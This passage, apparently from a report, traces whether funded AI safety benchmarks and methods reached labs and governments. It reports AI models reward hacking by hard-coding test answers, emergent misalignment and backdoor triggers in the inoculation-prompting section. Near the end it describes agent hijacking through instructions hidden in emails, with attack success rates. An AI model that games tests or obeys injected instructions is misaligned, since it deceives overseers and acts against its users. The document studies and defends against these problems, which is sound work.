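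SecureBio sometimes runs the VCT itself. OpenAI gave it access to two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the filters on biological content turned off. SecureBio measured a VCT score of 52.0% for the later version, higher than the score of any human expert who had taken the test. When SecureBio runs the test, there is little doubt that it is the intended one. But the published evidence comes from the grantee, and OpenAI may have done no more than lend the model and read the results. To assign a grade, the tracer needs OpenAI's own account, such as the GPT-5 system card, which lists SecureBio's outside tests.

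### When the lab runs a different version

The entry for o3 shows why the version of the test matters. OpenAI used a format in which the model picks the one correct answer to each question. o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so a reader of the card would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at solving problems in a virology laboratory. SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model must identify every correct answer and nothing else. When SecureBio used that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

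Guessing succeeds much less often in the harder format. If a question has five options and only one is correct, a random guess is right 20% of the time. If any combination of the five could be correct, there are 31 possible responses, and a random guess is right about 3% of the time. Partial knowledge also helps less, because a model that recognises one correct answer but misses another gets no credit. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores in the easier format may have been too close to the ceiling to show o3's improvement.

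SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 card came out, which is one reason not to blame OpenAI for ignoring the designers' advice. Another is that OpenAI used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one, which may account for a little of the gap between the two sets of scores. If the section on "multi-select" virology in the October 2026 addendum is about the VCT, OpenAI has since moved to the harder format. A grantee who wants labs to run a test as designed should publish the recommended settings no later than the questions.

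The human baseline comes from the harder test, on which SecureBio's experts averaged 22.1%, according to Anthropic. A model's score on the easier format will therefore look more impressive next to that baseline than it should. Ranking models by VCT scores from several cards would mix formats, question sets, and tests with and without images.

Even one lab's scores can shift when it changes its testing software. For the September 2026 card, Anthropic changed how it ran the VCT so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5 dropped from 59% to 55%, while Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't regard the differences as meaningful, which seems right, so a gap of three or four points between two models in these cards may be no evidence of which is better at virology. The nine-point gap between o3 and o1 is harder to dismiss,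 because SecureBio tested both in the same format.

A tracer often can't tell from the card which version a lab ran, or how the lab ran it. Reed and colleagues compared the three cards with STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, to measure how much the labs disclosed. They counted a criterion as partly met if the card contained the minimum information, and fully met if it contained all or most of what the standard recommends. The table gives the best result for any single test in each card.

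| System card | Best-reported test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench (biology research skills) | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind Gemini 2.5 Pro | VCT, tied with a test of weapons-related knowledge | 5 of 19 |

The totals differ because some criteria apply only to certain kinds of test. Reporting also varied within a card. For one set of long-form questions, OpenAI met only 8 of 22 criteria. A lab that copied the best practice from all three cards would have at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria and fully met 8.

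None of the three cards met the other seven criteria. No lab gave an example question, described in full how it had prompted and equipped the model, or stated what results would have led it to a different conclusion. The last omission matters most to a tracer, who needs that information to judge whether a test could have changed a decision.

These counts are old, and the three cards were among the most detailed of spring 2025, so the counts probably made the industry's reporting look better than it was. Reed and colleagues thought that reporting had improved over the years. The standard also isn't wholly independent of the test traced here. Seth Donoughe, SecureBio's director of AI, co-wrote the standard, and SecureBio has an obvious interest in labs following a test's recommended method. That doesn't make the criteria unreasonable. A more recent review by Simula, a Norwegian research institute,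 *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, found that outsiders still couldn't reproduce several of the strongest results in Anthropic's June 2026 card, partly because the results depended on internal software or on settings unavailable to the public. It found similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

### Whether a decision rested on the score

Anthropic's recent cards show that a lab can use a test routinely even when the results can change little. The company uses the VCT to help judge whether a model has reached its CB-1 threshold, meaning it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic applies extra safeguards to models that may have crossed this threshold. It considers a VCT score notable if it is at least the experts' 22.1%.

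In the June 2026 card, Anthropic reported VCT scores of 56% for Mythos 5, 57% for Mythos Preview, 50% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 47% for Claude Opus 4.8, all more than double the experts' score. Anthropic described the results of the VCT and two similar automated tests as "one indicator among several" in favour of the safeguards. It added that, given exercises with experts and the model's general strength, it would have treated Mythos 5 as having crossed CB-1 unless there was compelling evidence to the contrary. A VCT score of 45% or 65% would therefore almost certainly have led to the same decision. Only a very low score could have cast doubt on it, and probably not by itself.

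The test may have mattered more a year earlier. Anthropic first applied these stronger protections in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. It later explained that, because the model had performed better on Anthropic's evaluations, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific backgrounds develop such weapons. It then used a chart of Claude's rising VCT scores to argue that the risk was serious. This is the best public evidence that the VCT contributed to a lab's decision. But it falls short of the standard for "changed a decision", because Anthropic attributed the decision to its evaluations as a group and published the chart in an essay more than three months later. An internal memo from May 2025 that cited the VCT as a reason might meet the standard.

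Harder decisions now rest mostly on other evidence. Anthropic has a higher threshold, CB-2, for models that could replace scarce world-class experts in developing new weapons. Its strongest evidence on whether Mythos 5 met that threshold included an exercise in which teams of biologists worked with the model for 16 hours. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the card Anthropic published in November, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes similar exercises and agrees that the newer model falls short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear how high the numbers would have to be to change its conclusion. That would also make it hard for a tracer to show that any single test influenced Anthropic's judgment.

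OpenAI is also adding tests. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, picked out three biology tests that he hadn't seen before. OpenAI built two of them, and Sequitur Research, an outside group, built the third, which simulates laboratory work. Because Turner was selecting for new tests, his selection can't show whether OpenAI still ran the VCT. Since the tests can change from one card to the next, funders need to search the latest card even for a test that appeared in all the previous ones.

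Labs also drop tests. SecureBio built another test, which measures whether a model can design pieces of viral DNA that get past the checks of companies that sell synthetic DNA. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it planned to stop using this test because it increasingly doubted that the results showed whether the designs would work biologically. The threshold for "high concern" also changed between the June and September cards. In June, a model reached it by evading every screening method for at least one of ten pathogens. In September, a model had to meet all five scoring criteria for all ten pathogens on every method, which is far harder. A tracer who recorded only that both cards included a threshold would have missed this change.

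The strongest lead on whether a lab changed a decision comes from SecureBio's work on safeguards, not from the VCT. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the model on 26 October 2026. In a test of evading DNA screening, an early variant rarely refused requests when the separate biology filters were turned off. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which then supplied a variant that refused every such request. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

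The order of events fits SecureBio's account, and a change within three weeks of access is more specific evidence than anything in the VCT's record. But SecureBio had been testing an early variant, so OpenAI might have been planning to strengthen the refusals anyway. Every variant with the full set of production safeguards had refused the task from the start, so the change added a second layer of protection rather than closing a gap ordinary users could have reached. The account also comes from the grantee. A statement from OpenAI that it changed the model because of SecureBio's finding would be enough for the top grade.

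### How many tests reach more than one lab

To judge the significance of use by four labs, a funder needs to know how common it is. The largest recent count, in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026), covers every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned when they announced 139 models in 2025. The dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, contains 231 benchmarks. Of these, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in just one release. About 85 benchmarks therefore reached two or more developers, and only a few, such as the science test GPQA Diamond and the mathematics test AIME 2025, were very widely used.

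People at nonprofits made up 10.1% of the benchmarks' authors, compared with 43.9% in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the nonprofit share was 6.8% and the industry share 49.3%. The nonprofit figures understate what philanthropy pays for, because university researchers funded by a foundation, as with Cybench, count as academic authors. They may also overstate the role of independent nonprofits, because many of the nonprofit authors work at the Allen Institute for AI, which is one of the 11 developers.

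Baack and colleagues studied launch announcements and deliberately left out system cards. Companies write announcements to attract customers, and usually put the results of tests for dangerous abilities in the card. A safety test could therefore be missing from the dataset even if several labs use it in every round of testing. The figures do suggest that a benchmark rarely spreads beyond one developer merely because it exists, but a funder can't use them to work out what share of safety tests spread that far.

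To compare a funded test's spread with that of other tests, someone would have to record every test in a set of system cards, including those the funder had nothing to do with. The Future of Life Institute's comparison makes a rough version of this possible for biology. The VCT appears in some form for four developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Parts of LAB-Bench, built by the research group FutureHouse, appear for three, one of which had adapted the questions. WMDP, a test of knowledge related to weapons, appears for two, and most of the remaining tests appear for only one. By late 2025, the VCT had therefore spread to more developers than any comparable test, though LAB-Bench was close behind and the sample covers only one model per developer.

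### The lab half of the $25 million claim

Readers can use the same documents to check part of Open Philanthropy's claim that OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the agent benchmarks it had spent roughly $25 million on. Cybench is the natural place to start, since Open Philanthropy is known to have funded it.

The evidence supports the claim for Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute lists Cybench among the tests in the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the Frontier Model Forum's later testimony that Mythos had completed every task suggests that Anthropic was still using it in 2026. The institute also notes that Anthropic's safety policy had no formal threshold for cybersecurity at the time, so no Cybench score could have automatically triggered new safeguards. Because the Sonnet 4.5 card came out some months after Open Philanthropy made its claim, it confirms that Anthropic used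 the benchmark in 2025, but not that it was "already" doing so when the letter appeared. Confirming that would require an earlier card.

OpenAI's use of Cybench is harder to confirm. For GPT-5, the institute lists hacking competitions, simulated networks and an outside assessment by Pattern Labs, but not Cybench. A Cybench co-author reports that the US and UK institutes ran the test on OpenAI's o1, but that would be use by two governments, not by OpenAI. The entry for OpenAI and Cybench is therefore "no evidence found". Open Philanthropy may have had another benchmark in mind, or known of tests that OpenAI never published.

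The search also shows that xAI, which was missing from the claim, reported Cybench results for Grok 4. xAI ran the benchmark with Inspect, a free testing tool from UK AISI. A funder that relied on its own list of users would have missed xAI's use of Cybench.

A tracer could easily inflate the count by including two other agent benchmarks from the comparison. Anthropic reported results on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and Google DeepMind reported results on RE-Bench, which measures whether agents can do AI research. Google used RE-Bench only in part, running five of its tests and omitting two because of security concerns about internet access. Open Philanthropy asked researchers to build benchmarks of this kind, but it didn't necessarily pay for these two. Each should count towards the $25 million only if a grant record or the benchmark's own acknowledgements link it to the programme.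 Even then, RE-Bench wouldn't support the claim as worded, since Google isn't one of the users Open Philanthropy named.

The public record examined here therefore confirms that one of the two labs used one funded benchmark. Coefficient Giving could resolve the remaining cases with a one-page list of the benchmarks it funded and, for each, the first system card in which a lab reported a score.

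## Finding funded methods in how models are trained and guarded

Labs usually name a benchmark when they report a score, so a funder can search for the name. A method for training or guarding a model is harder to trace. Engineers can alter it, combine it with others, rename it, or keep it secret because it gives them an advantage. They may also have thought of it before the grantee published, in which case the grantee's paper will describe what the lab does even if the grant had no influence on the lab.

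Inoculation prompting is a good first case because a lab has confirmed using it. Developers use it when their training data or tasks encourage behaviour they don't want, such as cheating on a coding test. They leave the data unchanged and add an instruction that requests or permits that behaviour. The model learns to link the behaviour to the instruction, and mostly behaves better once developers remove the instruction.

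### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks the evidence for a method from weak to strong, using the grades of the uptake scale.

| Evidence | What it shows | Highest grade it supports alone |
|---|---|---|
| A lab's paper cites the work | Someone at the lab knows of it | Mentioned |
| The lab repeats or extends the work | Staff have tested it, perhaps only on a small model | Tried |
| A lab engineer says the lab uses it | Use in real training, if the engineer names the model or system | Tried |
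| A system card states that the lab trained a released model with it | Use in a model that customers have | Tried for one model; in routine use for several |

A researcher's exact words matter because they may be recommending a method that their lab doesn't use. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) describe training a Claude model on tasks where it could cheat. One of them, listing lessons from the project, wrote that labs would need "general techniques like inoculation prompting". It would be a mistake to record this recommendation from an Anthropic researcher as a statement that Anthropic uses the method.

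Even the strongest evidence in the table concerns the method, which the lab may not have got from the grantee. A tracer should therefore grade the method and the grantee's output separately. For inoculation prompting, the two grades differ widely.

### Who developed inoculation prompting, and who paid

Two groups published papers on the method in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) thank Open Philanthropy, Foresight and the Cooperative AI Foundation for grants. They did the work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research nonprofit. The other paper, *Inoculation Prompting* by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), names no funder. On Anthropic's website, however, Wichers and colleagues describe it as research from the Anthropic Fellows programme, which the company created to speed up safety research and develop new researchers. Two Anthropic employees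 advised the project.

Foundation money may also have supported the second paper. One of its authors worked at Redwood Research, a Coefficient Giving grantee, and several came from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Acknowledgements often omit whoever pays the authors' salaries, so a funder that searches only for its own name could miss work it helped pay for.

According to *Inoculation prompting*, the post that announced both papers, the groups learned of each other too late to merge their projects. They agreed instead to coordinate the release and use one name, which Tan's group had proposed. Otherwise, anyone tracing the method would have had to search for two names.

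Variants of the method have other names. Both papers cite a third group, led by Ariana Azarbal, that tested a version called "recontextualization". Another team developed "preventative steering", which pushes the model's internal activity towards the bad behaviour during training instead of asking for it in words. The method has also kept changing. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the idea to an earlier stage of training. On questions close to the training data, one version reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 0.49 to 0.21, although ordinary inoculation prompting did better. If a lab adopted this variant, it would be hard to say whose method the lab was using.

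The idea also has an earlier public source, from February 2025, when Betley and colleagues, including Tan, described *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, misbehaves much more widely. The effect did not appear when the training prompts asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Tan's group later concluded that this educational framing had worked as a kind of inoculation.

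### What the experiments found

In their first demonstration, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, the resulting model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals.

They then tested the method on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour that three datasets had caused. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The method also worked against a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. The instruction had to mention an unusual trigger but didn't have to name it.

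Wichers and colleagues focused more on whether a model would still learn useful skills. They trained a small model, Qwen 2 7B, entirely on coding solutions that cheated by hard-coding the expected answer. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. They found similar benefits in three other settings, including one where the training data taught a model to agree with users who were wrong about maths.

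The method is sensitive to wording. In the maths experiment, one instruction told the model to behave as though the user's answer was right. Changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective. In two of the six models that Wichers's group tested, inoculation also made the model more willing to misbehave when asked to. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) later reported that inoculated GPT-4.1 models gave misaligned answers under some harmless-looking system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), though the same prompts had no such effect on the original model.

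Both October papers tested the method only in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Anthropic uses it in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward it according to the results, so neither paper tested the method the way Anthropic uses it.

### What Anthropic has said

In the November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic called inoculation prompting an effective way to stop reward hacking (cheating to score well on training tasks) from leading to other bad behaviour. It said it had used the method on "a significant subset" of its coding environments since training Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, including the ones most open to reward hacking. A footnote cites both October papers. The card also mentions an inoculation prompt that encouraged the model to maximise its performance on objective grading criteria.

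This is strong evidence that the method was used, because the company that trains the models was describing its own practice, over several releases, in an official document. On the uptake scale, Anthropic had the method in routine use by late 2025.

The evidence for Tan's funded paper is much weaker. Anthropic was already using the method by May 2025, when it published the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, at least five months before either paper came out. The claim that the published paper led Anthropic to adopt the method fails a hoop test, because the paper would have had to come first.

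The grantees could have contributed in other ways. Anthropic's staff might have got the idea from the February paper on emergent misalignment, or from talking to its authors. They might equally have thought of it themselves, and the idea could even have passed from Anthropic to the researchers. Wichers's group, which two Anthropic employees advised, left reinforcement learning to future work. Anthropic later said that it was already using the method in reinforcement learning at the time. An internal note from early 2025 recording where the idea came from would probably settle the question.

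| Step | Best evidence | Grade or finding |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic knew of the paper by Tan's group | Footnote in the November 2025 card | Mentioned |
| Anthropic helped to test the method | Paper by Wichers's group, with Anthropic advisers | Tried |
| Anthropic trained released models with the method | Statement in the same card | In routine use |
| The paper by Tan's group led Anthropic to start | Use began at least five months earlier | Ruled out for the published paper |
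| The paper by Tan's group changed how Anthropic used the method later | None | No evidence found |

Open Philanthropy could therefore accurately report that it helped fund research Anthropic had cited, about a method Anthropic was already using. It would be misleading to say "Anthropic trains Claude with a method we funded", although a reader who saw only the footnote might well believe it.

The figures in the card also don't show how much inoculation prompting helped. On one of Anthropic's measures, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 14% of the time on coding tasks that invite cheating, and Claude Opus 4.5 never did. But Anthropic was already using inoculation prompting when it trained both models, so the difference can't be due to the method alone. The method's main purpose is to stop cheating from spreading into other behaviour, which these figures don't measure.

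### Filtering dangerous biology from training data

Models acquire most of their knowledge in *pretraining*, the first stage of training, when they process a huge collection of text. To keep a model from learning how to make a pathogen more dangerous, a developer can try to remove the relevant documents first. Typically a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, scores each document, and the developer discards those that score above some limit. The classifier needs examples of dangerous text, and an expert has to decide which topics count as dangerous.

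SecureBio reports that its datasets and lists of dangerous topics were "directly fed into the design of several frontier models" (Mueller and Donoughe). It says this work reduces the models' ability to help with catastrophic misuse while preserving their benefits, but gives no measurements.

SecureBio named five labs in its claim about its tests but none in this claim about filtering, so "several frontier models" could all have come from one company. "Fed into the design" might mean that a lab trained its filter on SecureBio's data, or that staff consulted the topic list while writing their own. Mueller and Donoughe also mention a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving and several grants from the Frontier Model Forum, but don't connect any of them to the filtering work.

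In the Claude Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic wrote that it had used several methods of cleaning and filtering data, "including deduplication and classification". That description could refer to a biology filter or a spam filter. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described an experiment in removing harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. This is enough to grade filtering as "tried" at Anthropic, but it doesn't show that Anthropic filtered a released model this way or that it used SecureBio's data.

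Research done outside the frontier labs can't show whether those labs use a method. In *Deep Ignorance*, published in 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues concluded that filtering pretraining data gives open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, safeguards that are hard to remove. This supports the case for filtering, but a lab could accept the conclusion and still not filter its own data.

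SecureBio's claim should be easier to check than the origin of inoculation prompting, because SecureBio delivered files. A funder could ask, in confidence, which lab received them, when they arrived, and which model the lab trained afterwards. A short message from the lab confirming that it had used the files in that model's filter would justify a grade of "tried", and the same confirmation for a second model would justify "in routine use". The lab might reasonably refuse to publish any of this, since attackers could use a list of the removed topics to learn what to look for. The claim is a good lead, but it should stay ungraded until somebody at a lab confirms it.

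### Pressure and inconvenience

On one simple account, a lab adopts a safety method when the pressure to use it outweighs the inconvenience. The pressure may come from the lab's leaders or employees, much as it does when companies spend money on animal welfare or reducing pollution. A method can be inconvenient because it needs different software, adds steps to a complicated process, or requires skills the lab lacks. On this account, a lab may ignore a good method because its people don't care, or don't care enough to put up with the trouble. Even strong pressure may fail if the method makes the model much worse or much more expensive.

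Inoculation prompting fits the account well. Tan and colleagues point out that it needs no extra data, no change to the training objective and no access to the model's internal workings. However, somebody has to know which bad behaviour to expect and find wording that works. When Wichers and colleagues used it on data that didn't contain the bad behaviour, one model became worse at following instructions, though another did not. Anthropic used it on only a subset of environments, which is consistent with that drawback.

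Repairing faulty training environments takes much more work than inoculation prompting, which only adds a sentence to a prompt. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company made such repairs that spring. It froze changes to the environments for roughly a month, rebuilt its review process, and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. It reinstated those only after fixing them. Given the difference in effort, it makes sense that Anthropic adopted inoculation prompting early, when it was less worried about reward hacking than it later became.

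The repairs also show that a lab that is worried enough will attempt work a funder might have judged too troublesome. Anthropic noticed reward hacking in Claude Sonnet 3.7 only late in training, and by early 2026 it was producing new environments faster than it could check them. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of the problem.

Filtering is a harder test. Labs should be under strong pressure to filter, since every frontier lab's safety framework mentions biological risk. But a lab has to filter its data before pretraining, and if it removes too much, it can't easily restore the knowledge. It also needs biologists to decide what is dangerous, which most AI companies aren't good at. SecureBio's topic lists would make that decision easier. If a lab did use them, the grant may have mattered because it reduced the lab's work, even if the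 idea of filtering was already well known.

The account leaves out substitutes for filtering. Anthropic already uses classifiers to block dangerous requests and answers while a model is running, and it can update them at any time. A lab with good classifiers may see less need to filter. Filtering has a clearer advantage for a developer that releases a model's weights, because users can switch off separate classifiers. Two labs equally concerned about biological risk could therefore face very different pressure to filter.

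The account can also become circular, because anyone who learns that a lab adopted a method can decide afterwards that the pressure must have been high. To avoid this, a funder should estimate both the pressure and the work of adoption before looking for uptake. For a new training method, it could ask lab staff which problem they most want to solve, and ask an engineer who doesn't know about the grant how many weeks adoption would take. If the account is right, other labs with reward hacking problems should also have adopted something like inoculation prompting. Anthropic's statements are evidence about only one lab, so that prediction is still open.

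### When no production use can be shown

Researchers have also studied ways to confine dangerous knowledge to one part of a model. In *gradient routing*, which both October papers cite, developers control which parts of the model change in response to particular training data. They can then remove or disable the part that holds the unwanted knowledge. Unlike filtering, this could let a lab keep the knowledge available to trusted biologists and switch it off for everyone else.

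Anthropic has published at least two studies of this general idea. According to summaries on its blog, a December 2025 study placed dangerous knowledge in a subset of a model's parameters so that developers could easily remove it, and a July 2026 study put such knowledge in modules that developers could switch on and off. A funder of the earlier research could therefore claim that Anthropic has tried the general idea, but not that labs use it in production, because neither summary mentions a released model.

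It would be just as wrong to conclude that no lab does. In the Claude Opus 4.5 card's section on training data and process, Anthropic mentions filtering and reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback, but not inoculation prompting. Almost 100 pages later, in a discussion of reward hacking, Anthropic says it had been using inoculation prompting for months. A tracer who read only the section on training would have recorded "no evidence found" for a method in routine use.

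Finding no public mention of a method is stronger evidence that a lab doesn't use it if labs usually disclose such things. Suppose a tracer thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab trains released models with a particular method. If the lab would mention it publicly 30% of the time, a thorough search that finds nothing lowers the chance only to about 15%. If the lab would mention it 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 2%. Labs nearly always report the results of their main safety tests, but they have much less reason to describe every step of training, so 30% is probably the more realistic disclosure rate for methods.

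A lab may also have good reasons to wait. Confining knowledge to one part of a model means changing how the lab pretrains it, which takes far more work than adding an instruction to a prompt. The method might work well in a small model but need years of further engineering to become practical in a large one. A funder could record "tried" and set a date to search again. It could also ask the lab's researchers what stopped them from using the method in a released model. If they name a specific obstacle, such as the cost of pretraining a second model for comparison, the next grant could pay to remove it.

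## Finding funded work in government testing

Government testing bodies often name the outside tests they run and explain how they changed those tests. The evidence comes from several kinds of records, which prove different things.

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published test report | The body ran the test on a named model and drew a conclusion | Whether anyone acted on the conclusion |
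| Public code | Staff adapted the test, and who wrote each part | Whether the body used it in an official test |
| Contract or tender | The body wanted the work enough to pay for it | Whether it used what it bought |
| Joint paper | Its staff worked with the grantee on that study | Whether they kept using the method afterwards |
| Staff list | A person with certain skills works there | Whether the body uses that person's earlier research |

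### The government half of the $25 million claim

Open Philanthropy claimed that the US and UK governments were already using some of the benchmarks it funded. Readers can check part of this claim because Open Philanthropy's public grant records identify the grants that came from its call for benchmarks.

Stanford's $2.9 million grant, which supported Cybench, is one of them. Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development* records another, for $2,946,250 in March 2024. FutureHouse released LAB-Bench, its test of biology research skills, in July 2024. The grant record doesn't name LAB-Bench, but the grant's purpose and timing fit, so it probably supported the test.

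Both benchmarks appear in government reports, and CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, ran them both times they first appeared.

| Report | Model tested | Funded benchmarks | What the testers concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Cybench, LAB-Bench | No measurable lead over the best comparison models at hacking; with tools, better than experts on DNA and protein sequences |
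| December 2024 | OpenAI o1 | Cybench, LAB-Bench | Solved 45% of Cybench tasks at least once in ten tries, against 35% for the best comparison model |
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | Cybench | Well behind the best US model at hacking and software tasks |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Cybench | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, still behind leading US models |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Neither in the results table | About eight months behind the US frontier overall |
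| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybench, as a "historical" benchmark | Hacking ability similar to that of a US model released in February 2026 |

The first report, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), came out before Open Philanthropy's letter, so the letter's "already" is accurate for the United States. CAISI ran Cybench in several rounds, so it was in routine use there through 2025. The two grants total $5.9 million, a little under a quarter of the $25 million.

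The British half of the claim is much harder to confirm. The two governments published the 2024 reports together but ran separate tests. In the second report, on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) say the American side ran Cybench. The British side chose its own 47 hacking challenges, 32 of them privately developed. Some of the 15 public ones could overlap with Cybench, but the report's summary of the tests doesn't identify them. UK AISI also withheld its biology findings on Claude. Jasper, the Cybench co-author who listed both institutes as users, is therefore right about the American one. The entry for the British one is "mentioned", because no evidence was found that it ran the test. Open Philanthropy may have learned of British use privately.

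These reports show no sign of work from three other grants made under the same call, so the entry for each is "no evidence found". Good Ventures' *New York University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* records $2,077,350 for one hacking benchmark, and Open Philanthropy recommended $1,721,079 for another at the University of Maryland. Open Philanthropy also gave $400,000 to Paul Bricman's project at Straumli.

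A fourth grant could easily be linked to government testing by mistake. Open Philanthropy recommended $800,000 to the University of Illinois for work on hacking benchmarks led by Daniel Kang, whose group later published one called CVE-Bench. CAISI also reports scores on a "CVE-Bench", but NIST labels that benchmark "CVE-Bench (Internal)" in its account of agents cheating on tests, which suggests that CAISI built its own. Until CAISI or Kang clarifies whether the two are related, the shared name isn't enough to show that CAISI used the group's work.

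### What the government did with the scores

Before running Cybench, CAISI fixed bugs in some of the tasks and let each agent take up to 100 steps, compared with 15 in the main comparison by Zhang and colleagues at Stanford. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 10% of the tasks in the Stanford test and an average of about 26% in the government's. A funder that quoted the Stanford score as the government's finding would badly understate what the model could do.

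Governments can add a lot to a benchmark. In the o1 test, experts from the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency read the transcripts and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were. But o1 solved only four more of the 40 tasks than the best comparison model, so its ten-point lead is weak evidence of a large advance.

Neither of the 2024 reports supports the top grade of the uptake scale. Both governments warned readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether a model was safe or appropriate to release. They shared early findings with the labs before release, so a lab could have acted on them. Only a record from the lab would show that it did.

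The DeepSeek evaluation came closer to a political decision. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes Representative Darin LaHood hoping it would win more support for a bill to ban DeepSeek on government devices. But the bill predated the evaluation, and Cybench was one of 19 benchmarks CAISI used, which covered censorship and security as well as hacking. LaHood's statement doesn't suggest that Cybench in particular mattered.

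Cybench also appeared in published results for only a short time. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, OpenAI's GPT-5 already scored 73.5% on Cybench. In the results of CAISI's May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the only hacking test was one CAISI had developed itself from 285 difficult challenges on a platform built by Arizona State University. CAISI still draws on old Cybench scores for its charts of progress over time. A funder should record the first and last round in which a government ran a test, because "CAISI uses Cybench" was true in 2025 but would be misleading now.

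### AgentDojo, a test that governments rebuilt

Researchers at ETH Zurich built AgentDojo to test whether attackers can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in material it reads, such as an email. A hijacked agent follows those instructions instead of doing what its user asked. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases.

AgentDojo's acknowledgements don't include any AI safety foundations. The researchers thank the Swiss National Science Foundation and armasuisse Science and Technology, part of Switzerland's defence procurement office, for supporting two of them. On this evidence, AI safety foundations shouldn't count AgentDojo among their successes, but it is more useful to them as a comparison. CAISI published its work with AgentDojo about seven months after the paper came out, so a good public test can reach a government quickly without money from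 the field's usual funders.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes how staff changed AgentDojo. They spent several days fixing bugs and connecting it to Inspect, UK AISI's testing software. They also added more serious goals for an attacker, including running untrusted software on the user's computer, stealing large amounts of data, and sending personalised phishing emails.

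They then tested an agent running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In AgentDojo's simulated workplace, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI developed new attacks aimed at this model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time on tasks that weren't used to develop them. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other settings. In a separate analysis of five malicious goals, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

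If CAISI had run AgentDojo unchanged, it would have reported a fairly reassuring result. The ETH team deserves credit for the simulated workplace and the scoring, which made the experiment much quicker, but the two governments' staff produced the attacks behind the main finding. "A government used our benchmark to discover a weakness" would be a fair summary if accompanied by a note that government staff produced those attacks.

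The public code is good evidence of what happened next. US AISI's *AgentDojo-Inspect* records that most of the American bug fixes went back into the Swiss original, so its later users benefit too. *AgentDojo*, the test's page in UK AISI's public library Inspect Evals, credits the American extension.

It is less clear whether AgentDojo became part of CAISI's routine work. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on leading US models. The announcement doesn't name the test. By July 2026, CAISI was using HijackEval, its own private benchmark with simulated email, calendars and documents. This setup sounds a lot like AgentDojo's simulated workplace, but CAISI's description doesn't mention AgentDojo.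 The safe grade is "tried", with a note that CAISI could say whether HijackEval was developed from AgentDojo.

CAISI has also explained its part in a joint paper on hijacking, a detail that few joint papers give. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest hosted by Gray Swan, a security company, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. Every model was hijacked at least once. CAISI contributed to the method of analysis and was due to receive data on the attacks, which it hoped would improve its own tests. This proves collaboration, but the improvement was still only planned. A tracer can look for signs of the attack data in later CAISI tests.

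### Arcadia's engineers and the Inspect platform

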